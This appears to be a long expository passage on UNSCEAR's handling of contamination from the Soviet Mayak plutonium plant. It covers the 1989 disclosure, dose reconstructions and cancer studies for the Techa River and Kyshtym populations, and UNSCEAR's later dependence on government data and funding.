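After Chernobyl, Mikhail Gorbachev's government relaxed censorship under its policy of openness, or glasnost. In spring 1989, Soviet voters chose a new parliament in partly free elections, and its members could question ministries in public. Residents of the Urals also had more reason to ask about contamination because officials were planning a nuclear power station at Mayak.

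Secrecy also protected less than before. Mayak had begun to shut down its plutonium reactors in 1987, and American scientists had described the contaminated area from published papers and maps ten years earlier. Foreign governments would learn little new about the Soviet arsenal from an admission in 1989.

The old data had also become useful, because the Soviet Union now had to recover from a nuclear accident that had contaminated large parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Recovery from such accidents was the subject of the Vienna symposium of November 1989. Nikipelov and his colleagues could present the country as having thirty years of experience with contaminated farmland in the Urals. The title of their paper referred to the clean-up as well as the accident.

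It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most to the officials who approved the announcement, but UNSCEAR does not seem to have been a reason. Soviet scientists had attended its sessions since 1956, and in all that time the obligation to share data had not led their government to disclose anything about Mayak.

### The Urals in UNSCEAR's reports

UNSCEAR's major reports appear every few years, so the change is easiest to see from one to the next.

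| Report | Military plutonium plants | Techa River and Kyshtym accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1977, 1982, 1988 | No exposure data, judging by the Committee's statement in 2000 | No dose estimates, on the same evidence |
| 1993 | Initial information on exposures | A summary of information on exposures along the Techa; a chapter on accidents |
| 2000 | Releases and doses for American and Russian plants | Techa, 6,200 man Sv; Kyshtym, 2,500 man Sv |
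| 2008 | Weapons production listed among the sources of exposure | A separate annex on exposures in accidents |

The entries for the three earliest reports are inferred from Annex C of the 2000 report, *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, where the Committee wrote that its 1993 report had included "initial information" on exposures from military plants. An earlier report could still have mentioned the accident in passing, but this wording makes an earlier dose estimate unlikely. The table's evidence for 2008 comes from the report to the General Assembly, in which UNSCEAR (2008) named nuclear weapons production alongside testing, medicine and natural background.

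UNSCEAR published its 1988 report when Chernobyl was public but Mayak was still secret. The report included *Acute radiation effects in victims of the Chernobyl accident* (Guskova, Barabanova and colleagues, 1988), a medical account that twelve Soviet specialists had prepared under the supervision of Angelina Guskova. Guskova had worked as a physician at Mayak from 1949 and had helped to coin the term "chronic radiation sickness" for what she saw in patients there. UNSCEAR was receiving excellent clinical evidence on one Soviet accident from a doctor who had known about Mayak's patients for nearly forty years but could not yet publish on them openly.

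The collective doses in the 2000 report came eleven years after the Soviet admission. UNSCEAR normally relies on peer-reviewed research and on information that governments submit at its request. Russian scientists first had to find the old records, reconstruct the doses and publish their results. Some of the work the Committee used for the Urals did not appear until 1997.

The Committee's 2000 discussion of the Russian plants does not mention any request to Moscow for data on the Urals, before or after 1989. This does not prove that nobody asked, because a published report might have left out a failed request. The references show that the information finally arrived through publications. Annex C cites about thirty communications to UNSCEAR's secretariat from national bodies and individual scientists, including one from the Russian atomic energy ministry in 1997, but for Mayak it cites only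 five works by Soviet or Russian specialists and the Committee's own 1993 report.

These five works were not independent of the plant. Gennady Romanov, who had worked at Mayak's research station, co-wrote three of them. He and his colleagues knew the records better than anyone else, and nobody else had measured the trace in 1957. The organization responsible for the releases was now publishing, but the Committee still relied on it, as it had during the years of secrecy.

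### Gaps and errors in the 2000 report

The Committee devoted about two pages to Mayak. It described the villagers' use of the river and noted that a heavy flood in April and May 1951 had contaminated meadows where they grazed cattle and made hay. It also gave the radionuclide composition of each main release.

Airborne iodine is the largest gap. The Committee stated that Mayak had released most of its iodine-131 between 1949 and 1956, but gave no figure for these emissions in its table. A neighbouring table gives a total for Hanford, because researchers had spent years reconstructing its releases from the records opened in 1986.

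The Committee used the lower of the two published totals, 22 TBq, for the dust from Lake Karachay. That total seems too small to account for the caesium deposits the Committee described, and a reviewer could have noticed the problem without further data from Russia.

The Committee was also tactful about why so little had been known. It wrote in its conclusions that governments had not fully revealed their nuclear tests because of military sensitivities, but it attributed the lack of information about weapons plants to "little recognition of exposure potentials" and limited monitoring. This is true of the Techa before the summer of 1951. The Committee did not mention that Soviet officials knew after that time that the river was dangerous and concealed the danger for almost four decades. Its members represented governments, including Russia's, which may explain the wording.

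### How much the dose estimates changed

Writers on this history sometimes claim that disclosure greatly changed the estimates of local doses but barely changed the world average. UNSCEAR's figures can be used to check both claims.

For the world average, the comparison is with weapons fallout. Gonzalez, in *Global levels of radiation exposure*, summarized the 1993 report for the International Atomic Energy Agency. All the atmospheric tests together had committed the world's population to a dose equal to 2.3 years of natural radiation, at 2.4 mSv a year. This figure did not include the production of weapons material. With a world population of about 5.4 billion, the calculation is:

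- weapons tests: 2.3 × 0.0024 Sv × 5.4 billion ≈ 30 million man Sv
- Techa and Kyshtym: 6,200 + 2,500 = 8,700 man Sv
- 8,700 ÷ 30 million ≈ 0.03 per cent

This comparison slightly understates the Urals' share, because more than 60 per cent of the average fallout dose per person will come after 2200. Bomb tests produced carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,700 years. By 1999 people had received an average of only about 1 mSv from fallout. If the world population over those years averaged roughly 3.5 billion, the collective dose by then was about 3.5 million man Sv, and the two releases from Mayak add a quarter of one per cent to it.

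Spread over the about 3 billion people alive at the end of the 1950s, 8,700 man Sv would be 0.003 mSv each, which people receive from natural sources in about eleven hours. The world average therefore hardly changed, and would still have changed very little if the estimates for the Urals had been ten times too low.

The local figures vary much more than the claim suggests. The table gives the Committee's collective doses for the Russian plutonium plants and the average dose calculated from each.

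| Source of exposure | People exposed | Collective dose (man Sv) | Average dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak's discharges to the Techa, 1949–1956 | 28,000 | 6,200 | 220 |
| Kyshtym accident, 1957 | 273,000 | 2,500 | 9 |
| Krasnoyarsk plant's discharges to the Yenisei, 1958–1991 | 200,000 | 1,200 | 6 |
| Tomsk plant's discharges to the Tom and Ob, 1958–1992 | 400,000 | 200 | 0.5 |

Before 1989, an estimate of a Techa villager's dose from worldwide fallout, the only man-made contamination then known to UNSCEAR, would have been about 1 mSv. The average dose from the river was 220 mSv. For people on the East Urals Radioactive Trace, the accident added an average of about nine times the dose from fallout, though people in the first villages to leave received far more. Along the Tom and the Ob, the disclosed contamination added less than people had already received from Soviet and foreign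 bomb tests.

The average dose on the trace is close to the average in Chernobyl's contaminated areas, where Bennett and colleagues estimate that residents received about 10 mSv in the first ten years, excluding the thyroid dose. But about six million people lived in those areas, more than twenty times as many as on the trace.

The disclosures mattered a great deal at the regional scale. According to the 2000 report, the world's civil nuclear industry had by the end of 1997 given a collective dose of about 8,500 man Sv to people living near its mines, reactors and reprocessing plants or in the surrounding regions. The two releases from Mayak gave slightly more. Anyone who had tried before 1989 to add up the local harm from civil and military nuclear installations would have left Mayak out.

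The Committee's totals are probably too low. They cover only residents, not Mayak's workers or the soldiers who cleaned up after the explosion. They count 28,000 people along the Techa but not those who lived along the rivers downstream, and they omit doses from the airborne iodine. The estimate for Kyshtym is also disputed. Standring and colleagues' figures for the people who moved away and those who stayed add up to 5,800 man Sv, more than twice the Committee's 2,500. Using the higher figure would raise the average on the trace from 9 to 21 mSv, but the share of the world's fallout dose only from 0.03 to 0.04 per cent.

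The records came out too late to prevent most of these doses. By the mid-1990s, the average resident near Mayak was receiving about 0.11 mSv a year from the contamination, less than a twentieth of the dose from natural background radiation. But the Committee noted that the Techa was still a significant source of exposure for some people who lived beside it.

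## Doses and cancer risks recalculated from the opened records

The collective doses in UNSCEAR's 2000 report came from early reconstructions, which Russian and American scientists have revised several times since. Nobody had measured the early discharges into the Techa, so the doses could not be looked up in the opened archives. Scientists had to model the discharges and then check the results against the villagers' bones and teeth.

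Most of this work came from a research programme that the US Department of Energy began funding in 1994, under a joint committee of American and Russian government agencies. The department's *Program History* describes about 15 American scientists working with more than 150 Russian scientists and technicians, on a budget of $2.775 million in fiscal year 2019. The European Commission paid for related projects, including one from 2005 to 2009 and another from 2010 to 2015. In one early project, described in the department's *Completed Projects*, staff in Chelyabinsk scanned medical records going back to 1951, with addresses, dose measurements and causes of death.

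The American scientists helped build the dose models and analysed data on individual people. UNSCEAR had never had that kind of access through member-state submissions. The original records stayed in Russian state institutes.

### Estimating the discharges

A source term for the Techa has to give how much of each radionuclide left the plant and when. In the version that Ostroumova and colleagues used in 2008, caesium-137 made up 12.2 per cent of the total activity and two isotopes of strontium another 20.4 per cent. Scientists had reconstructed much of this from river surveys that began in the summer of 1951 and from what they knew of the plant's chemistry.

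Yuri Mokrov, a scientist at Mayak, published his own reconstructions from plant records in the early 2000s. He argued that the discharges had contained much more short-lived activity than the dose calculations assumed. This seriously challenged those calculations, because short-lived radionuclides in the silt would have given off strong gamma radiation in 1950 and 1951 and then decayed before most of the surveys.

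Marina Degteva's group in Chelyabinsk then reviewed previously unavailable plant documents. In 2012 it estimated the total at about 114 PBq, roughly half of it from accidental releases rather than routine discharges. Alexander Akleyev, who headed the Chelyabinsk centre, gives a nearly identical 115 PBq in *Evolution of the Research Performed in the Urals Research Center* (2024). The 2012 total is only about 12 per cent above the earlier 102 PBq. The revision mattered more for the timing of the releases and their mixture of radionuclides, which affect some organs much more than others.

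### The versions of the dosimetry system

The Techa River Dosimetry System (TRDS) is a set of computer programs that calculates a dose for each organ, person and year. Tolstykh, Shishkina and Sharagin, in *Retrospective Dosimetry in the Southern Urals*, review its development over thirty years. The risk studies have used four main versions:

| Version | What it changed |
|---|---|
| TRDS-2000 | Gave each person the average dose for their village and age, adjusted for how long they had lived there; used one representative location for each village |
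| TRDS-2009 | Took more account of individual circumstances, and gave consistently higher doses than TRDS-2000 |
| TRDS-2016D | Calculated one best estimate per person from the revised discharges, body measurements and house locations, and added doses from the 1957 accident |
| TRDS-2016MC | Kept the same equations and average inputs, but calculated 1,500 possible doses for each person to show the uncertainty |

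To calculate the external dose, the program applies the radiation level on the riverbank to the share of the year a person spent there, and lower levels to time spent elsewhere outdoors or inside a house. The later system divides nine villages on the upper Techa into 47 areas, because a family living beside the water could receive many times the dose of a family at the far end of the village.

For the internal dose, the program first estimates how much of each radionuclide a person swallowed in a year. The formula in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* can be written as:

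Iᵣ = I_ref × f × α × ξ × Rᵣ

- **I_ref** is the strontium-90 that an adult in a reference village took in that year. There are two reference villages. Metlino stopped using river water in August 1951, while people in Muslyumovo went on using it, as in most other villages.
- **f** adjusts for location. Scientists found it by comparing the strontium in the bodies of long-term residents of each village.
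- **α** adjusts for age, since children drank different amounts of water and milk.
- **ξ** adjusts for the individual. If someone's body held twice the strontium that the model predicts for a person of the same village, age and sex, ξ is 2. Without a measurement of the person or their household, it is 1.
- **Rᵣ** is the amount of radionuclide r taken in for each becquerel of strontium-90. For strontium-90 itself, it is 1.

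This example uses invented numbers for a child in 1950. The reference intake is 1,000 kilobecquerels (kBq), the child's village had half the contamination of the reference village, and a child of that age took in 0.8 times as much as an adult. A later measurement found 1.5 times the expected strontium in the child's body. The plant's records suggest 0.4 Bq of caesium-137 for each becquerel of strontium-90.

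- strontium-90: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 600 kBq
- caesium-137: 600 × 0.4 = 240 kBq

The program multiplies each intake by a dose factor for each organ. Suppose that a kilobecquerel of bone-seeking strontium-90 gives 0.2 mGy to the bone marrow but only 0.001 mGy to the stomach, while a kilobecquerel of caesium-137 gives 0.01 mGy to both. Now suppose that newly opened records show twice as much caesium in the discharges:

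| Organ | From strontium-90 (mGy) | From caesium-137 (mGy) | Total (mGy) | Total with caesium doubled (mGy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow | 120 | 2.4 | 122.4 | 124.8 |
| Stomach | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The marrow dose rises by 2 per cent and the stomach dose by 80 per cent. The real program works on the same principle but covers eight radionuclides and adds up the doses from many years. Scientists could measure strontium in people, so the plant's records have little influence on the marrow dose, which matters for leukaemia. The records have much more influence on the doses to soft organs, where most other cancers arise.

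### Checking the records against the villagers' bodies

Strontium-90 stays in bone for decades, so it could still be measured in the villagers long after they drank it. It emits only beta particles, which rarely leave the body. *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* (Giussani, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) explains that these particles give off X-rays as they slow down, which a detector outside the body can count. Scientists then estimate the original intake using a model of how the skeleton loses strontium with age.

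Teeth help date the strontium intake because enamel forms in childhood and exchanges very little material afterwards, so the teeth of people born in different years hold strontium from different years. The developers combined tooth measurements with readings from water and milk to estimate the yearly intake at Muslyumovo. For Metlino, they also used old measurements of radioactivity in residents' excreta. For the 1957 trace, they had measurements from bone samples and food.

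About 6,500 people have a strontium measurement of their own that the program can use, and about 8,500 others have one from someone in their household. These measurements reduce the uncertainty in the intake by about 40 per cent. A man from Nadirovo, 50 km downstream, and a woman from Novoe Asanovo have almost the same average marrow dose, but his is less uncertain. He had 19 body measurements between 1976 and 1989, and about two-thirds of his 1,500 calculated doses lie between roughly 0.45 and 1.8 Gy. She had none, and about two-thirds of her doses lie between about 0.14 and 2.2 Gy.

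Laboratories can check the external dose separately with electron paramagnetic resonance (EPR), which uses a magnetic field to count the long-lived free radicals that radiation leaves in tooth enamel. Scientists have also counted rearranged chromosomes in white blood cells and measured the dose absorbed by building walls in the Metlino area. The program's average doses agreed well with those from enamel and chromosomes. *EPR-based uncertainty validation of the calculated external doses* also compared the width of the calculated ranges with enamel doses from 220 people.

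These checks do not depend on Mayak's discharge logs, although Russian state institutes made most of the measurements. Giussani and colleagues found that enamel and chromosome tests work best when radionuclides are spread almost evenly through the body, which strontium is not. No test can identify which radionuclide caused the damage. A body measurement from 1976 cannot detect radionuclides that had decayed by 1955, so for these the program still relies on the reconstructed discharges.

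Airborne iodine has the weakest evidence, because nobody measured the villagers' thyroids while the iodine was there. In 2000, UNSCEAR had no figure for Mayak's iodine-131 emissions. Akleyev puts them at 38 PBq, compared with Hanford's 27 PBq. Scientists have used limited emission data, weather records and assumptions about diet to estimate an average thyroid dose of about 200 mGy for 29,735 people in the Techa cohort. The highest average estimates, about 7 Gy, are for people born near the plant in 1948.

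### Cancer among the Techa villagers

The Techa River Cohort consists of nearly 30,000 people born before 1950 who lived beside the river at some time between 1950 and 1960. Scientists compare cancer rates at different doses within the cohort. In the simplest model, the rate is:

rate = baseline rate × (1 + β × dose)

β is the excess relative risk (ERR) per gray. If β is 0.6, a dose of 0.1 Gy raises the cancer rate by 6 per cent.

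The following estimates are for deaths from solid cancers, which are all cancers except those of the blood and lymphatic system. The first comes from *Protracted Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in the Extended Techa River Cohort* (Krestinina, Preston and colleagues, 2005). *Solid cancer mortality in the Techa River cohort (1950-2007)* repeated the analysis with the next version of the dose estimates. Dale Preston, an American statistician who worked on the cohorts for many years, presented the latest estimate in *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (2024).

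| Study | Doses | People | Solid cancer deaths | ERR per gray (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krestinina and colleagues | TRDS-2000 | 29,873 | 1,842 | 0.92 (0.2 to 1.7) |
| *Solid cancer mortality in the techa river cohort (1950-2007)* | TRDS-2009 | 29,730 | 2,303 | 0.61 (0.04 to 1.27) |
| Preston, including people from the 1957 trace | TRDS-2016 | 47,950 | 3,783 | 0.60 (0.18 to 1.07) |

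The estimated risk per gray fell by a third between the first two versions, but the number of deaths attributed to radiation barely changed. Using data to the end of 1999, *Analysis of Solid Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort* (2008) attributed about 2.6 per cent of 1,854 deaths to radiation, or 48. The 2007 update attributed about 50. When a similar number of deaths is attributed to higher doses, the estimated risk per gray is lower. The longer follow-up also changed the data, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that chance alone could explain the difference.

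The latest interval is narrower mainly because the cohort is larger. Scientists merged the two groups because they lived in the same region, with similar medical care and living standards. The average dose in Preston's analysis is 37 mGy, which at 0.6 per gray would account for roughly 80 of the 3,783 deaths. A few people received far more. Among the 48,036 people with TRDS-2016MC doses, the mean stomach dose is 0.04 Gy and the highest is 0.98 Gy, while the mean bone marrow dose is 0.21 Gy and the highest is 6.75 Gy.

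Studies of new cancer cases give similar results. Davis, Krestinina and colleagues (2015), in *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort*, followed 17,435 people from 1956 to 2007 and found an excess of 7.7 per cent at 100 mGy, or 0.77 per gray. Excluding cancer of the oesophagus lowered the excess to 6.3 per cent, but cancer incidence still rose with dose.

Results for individual types of cancer are much less certain. Ostroumova and colleagues estimated an excess relative risk of 5.0 per gray for breast cancer in the Techa cohort, with an interval from 0.8 to 12.8, based on 109 cases. A pooled study of atomic-bomb survivors and medical patients had found 0.86. The Techa interval just includes that value, so the results are compatible, and the higher estimate does not show that slow exposure is six times as dangerous.

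### Cancer among the Mayak workers

The plant's own workers received much higher doses, and most wore film badges. *Radiation effects on mortality from solid cancers* covers 25,757 people first employed between 1948 and 1982, with deaths counted up to 2008. Of these workers, 1,825 died of solid cancers outside the lung, liver and bone, where plutonium collects. The excess relative risk for external gamma radiation was 0.16 per gray (0.07 to 0.26), or 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) after allowing for plutonium.

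Plutonium doses are harder to estimate than gamma doses, because scientists infer them mostly from traces in urine, and many early workers gave no samples. For the lung, the typical uncertainty is a factor of 2.8 for plutonium but only 1.3 for gamma radiation. Gilbert, Sokolnikov and colleagues (2013), in *Lung Cancer Risks from Plutonium*, warned that measurement errors alone had probably led to serious underestimates of the plutonium risk. When Stram, Sokolnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Lung Cancer in the Mayak Workers Cohort*, allowed for dose uncertainty, lung cancer still rose with both kinds of radiation, but the intervals for plutonium became much wider, while the estimate for gamma radiation hardly changed.

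The evidence on liver cancer is limited. *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* reviews an analysis of workers followed until 2003, in which the excess relative risk (ERR) per gray of plutonium dose was 2.6 for men (0.7 to 6.9) and 29 for women (9.8 to 95). Only 26 of the 75 workers who had died of liver cancer had a plutonium dose estimate.

### What the cohorts added to the atomic-bomb evidence

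Most estimates of radiation risk come from the Life Span Study of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received most of their dose within seconds. Workers and members of the public usually receive theirs over years, and cells may repair some of the damage during that time. *Joint Coordinating Committee for Radiation Effects Research* (JCCRER) gives this as a reason for the joint American-Russian committee's work. According to the Department of Energy (2020), the Techa studies address whether risk stays proportional to dose, with no safe threshold, when the dose arrives slowly.

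UNSCEAR already had a rule for slow exposure. UNSCEAR (1994) estimated from the Life Span Study that a dose of 1 Sv gives a lifetime risk of about 12 per cent for fatal cancer, including 1 per cent from leukaemia. It had advised dividing such estimates by a small factor for doses below 0.2 Sv. Dividing by two gives 6 per cent, and other ways of projecting lifetime risk give 4 to 6 per cent. The Committee kept 5 per cent per sievert as its nominal value.

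The same report devotes a few sentences to some of the Committee's first findings on the health of people exposed by Mayak. It describes some evidence of extra leukaemia among 28,000 people along the Techa, at a level "not inconsistent" with the bomb survivors' risk. Workers with the highest doses had clear excesses of cancer. UNSCEAR still took its general risk estimates from Japan, and wrote that people exposed to environmental releases had provided little information on risk.

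Later Techa results showed that cancer increases with dose in an ordinary population of men, women and children exposed slowly. This is strong evidence against the idea that slow exposure at these doses is harmless, but it does not establish whether the risk estimated from the survivors should be halved for slow exposure. Preston called the average risk roughly comparable to the survivors', which would favour not halving it. However, the interval around his estimate of 0.6 per gray runs from 0.18 to 1.07, so it also includes half that estimate, 0.3. The estimate for the Mayak workers is lower and favours halving, though they were adults and had a different mix of exposures.

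Without the division, the rough estimate of 290 eventual cancer deaths among people exposed on the East Urals Radioactive Trace would double.

Preston also found that, unlike in the Japanese pattern, the relative risk among the Urals villagers did not differ significantly between men and women and increased with age at death. With so few radiation-related deaths, either result could change with more data.

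UNSCEAR returned to the subject in its 2017 report, with an annex on cancer risk from environmental exposure at low dose rates, in which the Techa studies are part of the evidence. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) has used the Urals data more directly. Rühm and colleagues describe the main uses:

- The ICRP's 2021 publication on cancer risk from plutonium and uranium relied heavily on the Mayak workers.
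- One task group is using both cohorts to review the reduction factor for slow exposure, and others are studying circulatory disease and the overall harm from cancer.
- ICRP specialists have used measurements from villagers and workers to improve their models of how strontium, americium and plutonium move through the body.

### Migration, missing deaths and dose errors

A third of the people in Preston's merged cohort had moved out of the region (8,509) or been lost to follow-up (7,369). Russian address offices often could not say what had happened to them. The breast cancer study by Ostroumova and colleagues lacked vital status (alive or dead) for 37 per cent of the women who had left and 8 per cent of those who had stayed.

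In response, they counted each woman only while she lived in the study area, excluding cancers diagnosed elsewhere and the years she spent there. This makes the study weaker but biases it only if people who left had a different cancer risk for reasons connected with their dose. The scientists saw no sign that losses depended on dose.

This reply is reasonable but needs some caution, because the Soviet government moved people out of contaminated villages, so migration was partly related to dose from the start. By Preston's figures, 28 per cent of those in the merged cohort exposed only on the Techa had left or been lost, compared with 42 per cent of those exposed only on the 1957 trace, whose doses were lower. Preston found no significant difference in risk between the groups, which makes a large bias less likely.

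*Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, published in March 2026, compared all 22,377 Mayak workers in its cohort with a subgroup of 13,156 residents. The average gamma doses were almost the same, at 0.43 and 0.42 Gy, so at least in that cohort, restricting the study to residents did not select people with unusual doses.

Missing diagnoses are another concern. From 1956, Soviet doctors had to report new cancers, but no case records exist for the first six years after 1950, and the cause of death was unknown for 13 per cent of women who died in the study area. Ostroumova and colleagues argued that neither doctors nor residents knew the doses, so doctors had no reason to diagnose more cancers in people with high doses. That is probably right for ordinary district clinics, but it is less convincing for villages on the upper river, where specialists who knew about the radiation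 had examined people since the 1950s.

Comparisons with outside populations are inconclusive. The women in the study had 37 per cent more breast cancer than Russian rural rates predicted, but 19 per cent less than the rates for all Russian women predicted. Because either population could serve as a baseline, the main analyses compare people within the cohort.

Some dose errors partly cancel out across the cohort, as when one villager drank more river water than average and another drank less. But an error in the discharge figures or in a village's average intake shifts many people's doses together, and adding more people does not remove it. The 2023 dosimetry system has 1,436 parameters whose errors each affect several people.

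Ignoring shared errors makes a study look more precise than it is. In a simulation based on the Mayak workers, standard 95 per cent intervals for the effect of plutonium contained the true value only about 60 per cent of the time. A corrected method raised this to 94 per cent, and Stram and colleagues applied it to lung cancer among the workers. In 2023 the developers of the Techa system were still working on its use for solid cancers. They admitted that many of their uncertainty ranges came from expert judgement and that they might have left out important sources of error.

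In 2008, Ostroumova and colleagues expected better dose estimates to reduce the uncertainty for individuals without changing the risk estimates much. The risk estimate for solid cancer deaths later fell from 0.92 to 0.61 per gray, which is more than their prediction suggested but still well within the original interval. Risk rose with dose in the analyses using all three sets of dose estimates, but the size of the increase remains uncertain by a factor of about six, from 0.18 to 1.07 per gray.

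### The end of American funding

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Department of Energy ended its support for the programme. According to Rühm and colleagues, the programme's scientific review group recommended finishing the data analysis in five remaining projects and publishing the results. These projects covered doses and cancer among the Techa population and the workers, and a store of human tissue. The ICRP decided in 2022 not to spend money in Russia or Belarus or accept any from institutions there, but it encouraged individual experts from all countries to continue working with it.

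The ICRP held a workshop in Vienna on 24 and 25 May 2024 at the Department of Energy's suggestion. More than 500 people from over 60 countries registered, and about 50 attended in person. American and Russian scientists jointly presented the unfinished projects, and one session dealt with keeping the data in an American government archive.

In his talk, Preston showed what further follow-up could provide. The larger SUPER cohort, which adds people born after the first releases, has 62,904 members. By the end of 2016, 4,221 of them had died of solid cancer and 262 of leukaemia, while 12,336 were known to be alive. He projected another 947 solid cancer deaths by the end of 2029, which would increase the total by more than a fifth. Those deaths can be counted only if someone continues to trace the members and record why they died. Bone marrow doses also needed more work before scientists could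 complete the new leukaemia analysis.

More results appeared in 2025. *Lung Cancer Incidence in the Southern Urals Population Exposed to Radiation Cohort* (Silkin, 2025) used the enlarged cohort, and *Lifetime Risk of Lung Cancer Death from Inhaled Plutonium Intake* (Kuznetsova, Sokolnikov and colleagues, 2025) applied new models of plutonium in the body to the Mayak workers. Both groups work at Russian institutes. In August, an American university announced findings on the workers' liver cancers in *Rate of Rare Liver Cancer High Among Russian Nuclear Workers, Particularly Women* (Georgetown Lombardi, 2025). In December, the editors of *Radiation and Environmental Biophysics* introduced a special collection for the programme's remaining papers.

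## What UNSCEAR can obtain from governments now

UNSCEAR still cannot inspect sites or demand records. Since American support for research in the Urals ended, it has depended on what Russian institutes publish and what the Russian government chooses to send. For other countries, it similarly reads the scientific literature and asks governments to fill in questionnaires.

### Contact persons and questionnaires

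A participating government names a national contact person, who gathers figures from hospitals, employers, nuclear plants and laboratories and enters them on the Committee's online platform. There are three global surveys:

- **Medical:** how many X-ray examinations, scans and radiation treatments patients receive, and the typical dose from each.
- **Occupational:** how many workers each industry exposes to radiation, and their recorded doses.
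- **Public:** discharges from nuclear sites, and natural radioactivity in soil, air, food and homes.

The surveys are older than the platform. The health data catalogue GHDx's entry *United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation Survey 2004* describes questionnaires on most of the same subjects that the secretariat sent to "designated officers". Getting answers has been a persistent problem. The UN Information Service (2017) reported that the Committee ended its annual session in June 2017 by publicly calling for data on patients and workers, and that it hoped for wide participation by mid-2018. Chen (2024), in *A summary of updated UNSCEAR evaluations on medical and occupational exposures*, was still calling on countries to take part.

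UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation* (2024) gives the latest figures on participation. The Committee had 112 national contact persons, but only 61 states had sent data for its new evaluation of public exposure by December 2023. That is 32 per cent of the UN's 193 members, and a little over half of the contact persons if each represents a different country. The count does not show how complete each state's data were. Language may explain some of the gap, since the Committee asked its secretariat to look into offering the questionnaires in languages other than English.

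A group of 57 experts from 20 member states and four international bodies combined the returns with literature published since 2007 and data from eight international and regional organizations. Simon Cornu (2025), a French specialist who has served on her country's delegation, describes all these sources as publicly accessible. The range of sources is wider than the 1955 text provided for, but it still excludes unpublished documents from plant workers or exiles.

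The Committee has written criteria for judging the quality of exposure data and epidemiological studies, and national delegations comment on each draft. *Results of the 72nd Session* (Akleyev, Azizova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a draft on radiation and cancer received 1,008 comments from 18 countries and two international organizations. Of these, 317 were about substance, and 43 needed discussion at the session in June 2025. The delegates went back to check the primary data before approving a second draft, on heart and circulatory disease.

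This review is thorough, but it can cover only evidence that someone has sent or published. The people who assess the data also still overlap with those who produce it, as in the 1950s, when Merril Eisenbud helped assess data from his own laboratory. Akleyev leads the Russian delegation, and the institute where he and Azizova work studies the people exposed to radiation from Mayak.

### Estimating for countries that send nothing

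The evaluation of public exposure raised the world's average annual dose from natural sources by a quarter:

| Natural source | Earlier estimate (mSv a year) | 2024 estimate (mSv a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing in radon, thoron and their decay products | 1.26 | 1.8 |
| Radionuclides in food and water | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Gamma rays from soil and rock | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Cosmic rays | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.4 | 3.0 |

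UNSCEAR attributed the change to improved methods and more varied data, so people are not necessarily receiving more radiation. Its radon estimate now covers over 60 per cent of the world's population, up from less than 40 per cent.

An increase of 0.6 mSv for each of 8 billion people comes to 4.8 million man Sv a year, about 550 times the total collective dose that the Committee had estimated for the Techa and Kyshtym together. Although no country had been hiding its radon, gaps in national radon surveys therefore changed the world total far more than the Soviet Union's concealment did.

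Data on the remaining 40 per cent of people could change the radon figure again. If the people covered by data receive an average of 1.8 mSv and everyone else receives an average of 2.5 mSv, the world average would be 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.1 mSv. The Committee could not include a full uncertainty analysis because of the nature of the data, so readers cannot tell how likely such an error is.

Medical exposure shows how the Committee has filled in for countries that do not answer. In its 2008 report it sorted countries into four health-care levels by their number of doctors, from at least one per 1,000 people (level I) to fewer than one per 10,000 (level IV). It then applied the average from the countries with data to everyone in that level. For diagnostic X-ray examinations, the calculation was roughly:

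- level I: 1.54 billion people × 1.332 examinations each = 2.05 billion
- level II: 3.15 billion people × 0.332 = 1.05 billion
- levels III and IV: 1.75 billion people × 0.02 = 0.035 billion
- world: about 3.1 billion examinations a year

UNSCEAR would count 16.6 million examinations for a level II country of 50 million people that sent no data. The evidence was weakest for levels III and IV, where few countries had usable records. If the true rate in countries at those levels were five times the estimate, the world total would rise by less than 5 per cent.

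### Staff and money

UNSCEAR planned to start a new two-phase medical survey in 2026, but has had trouble paying for the work it already has. In 2024 the UN released only 60 per cent of its regular budget for non-staff costs. Sixteen member states paid for their own delegates to attend that year's session, and three evaluations planned for 2020 to 2024 had not begun.

According to Akleyev and colleagues, the UN cut its 2025 budget by about 20 per cent after several countries reduced or delayed their payments, and the Committee's budget also fell. An acting secretary had run the secretariat for almost a year. The Committee postponed its study of radiation and the eye until 2026, and the chair warned that the medical evaluation might also be delayed. Delegates had approved the evaluation of public exposure in May 2024, but it was still unpublished in December 2025, when Simon Cornu gave its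 expected date as "fin 2025 ?" ("end of 2025?").

The Assembly had approved two new posts for the secretariat, yet in October 2025 the 

 was still urging the UN to finish recruiting for the secretariat, in its *EU Statement* (2025). It also hoped that UN80, a reform programme for the whole organization, would find a better way to support the Committee's staff.

The Committee was short of money long before this. Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002) describes a two-year budget of $674,000, about half the level of a decade earlier, and a cancelled annual meeting. Poland's representative, Zbigniew Jaworowski, thought the UN was punishing the Committee for finding that Chernobyl had caused few health effects. The Committee's scientific secretary attributed the shortage to general cuts at the UN and a vacant post during the budget talks. Nothing in the article except the timing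 supports Jaworowski's view.

These shortages limit how often the secretariat can follow up on missing or unusual returns. They also make the Committee more dependent on government donations. Six states paid into its trust fund in 2024, but UNSCEAR called this funding neither predictable nor sustainable.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The whole world knew about the accident within hours. To estimate what people had received, however, UNSCEAR needed mostly Japanese evidence:

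| Evidence | Main source |
|---|---|
| Reactor conditions, readings on the site, workers' doses | The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) |
| Soil surveys, food tests, evacuation records, thyroid measurements | Japanese ministries, Fukushima Prefecture and universities |
| Gamma surveys from aircraft | The US Department of Energy, later with Japanese agencies |
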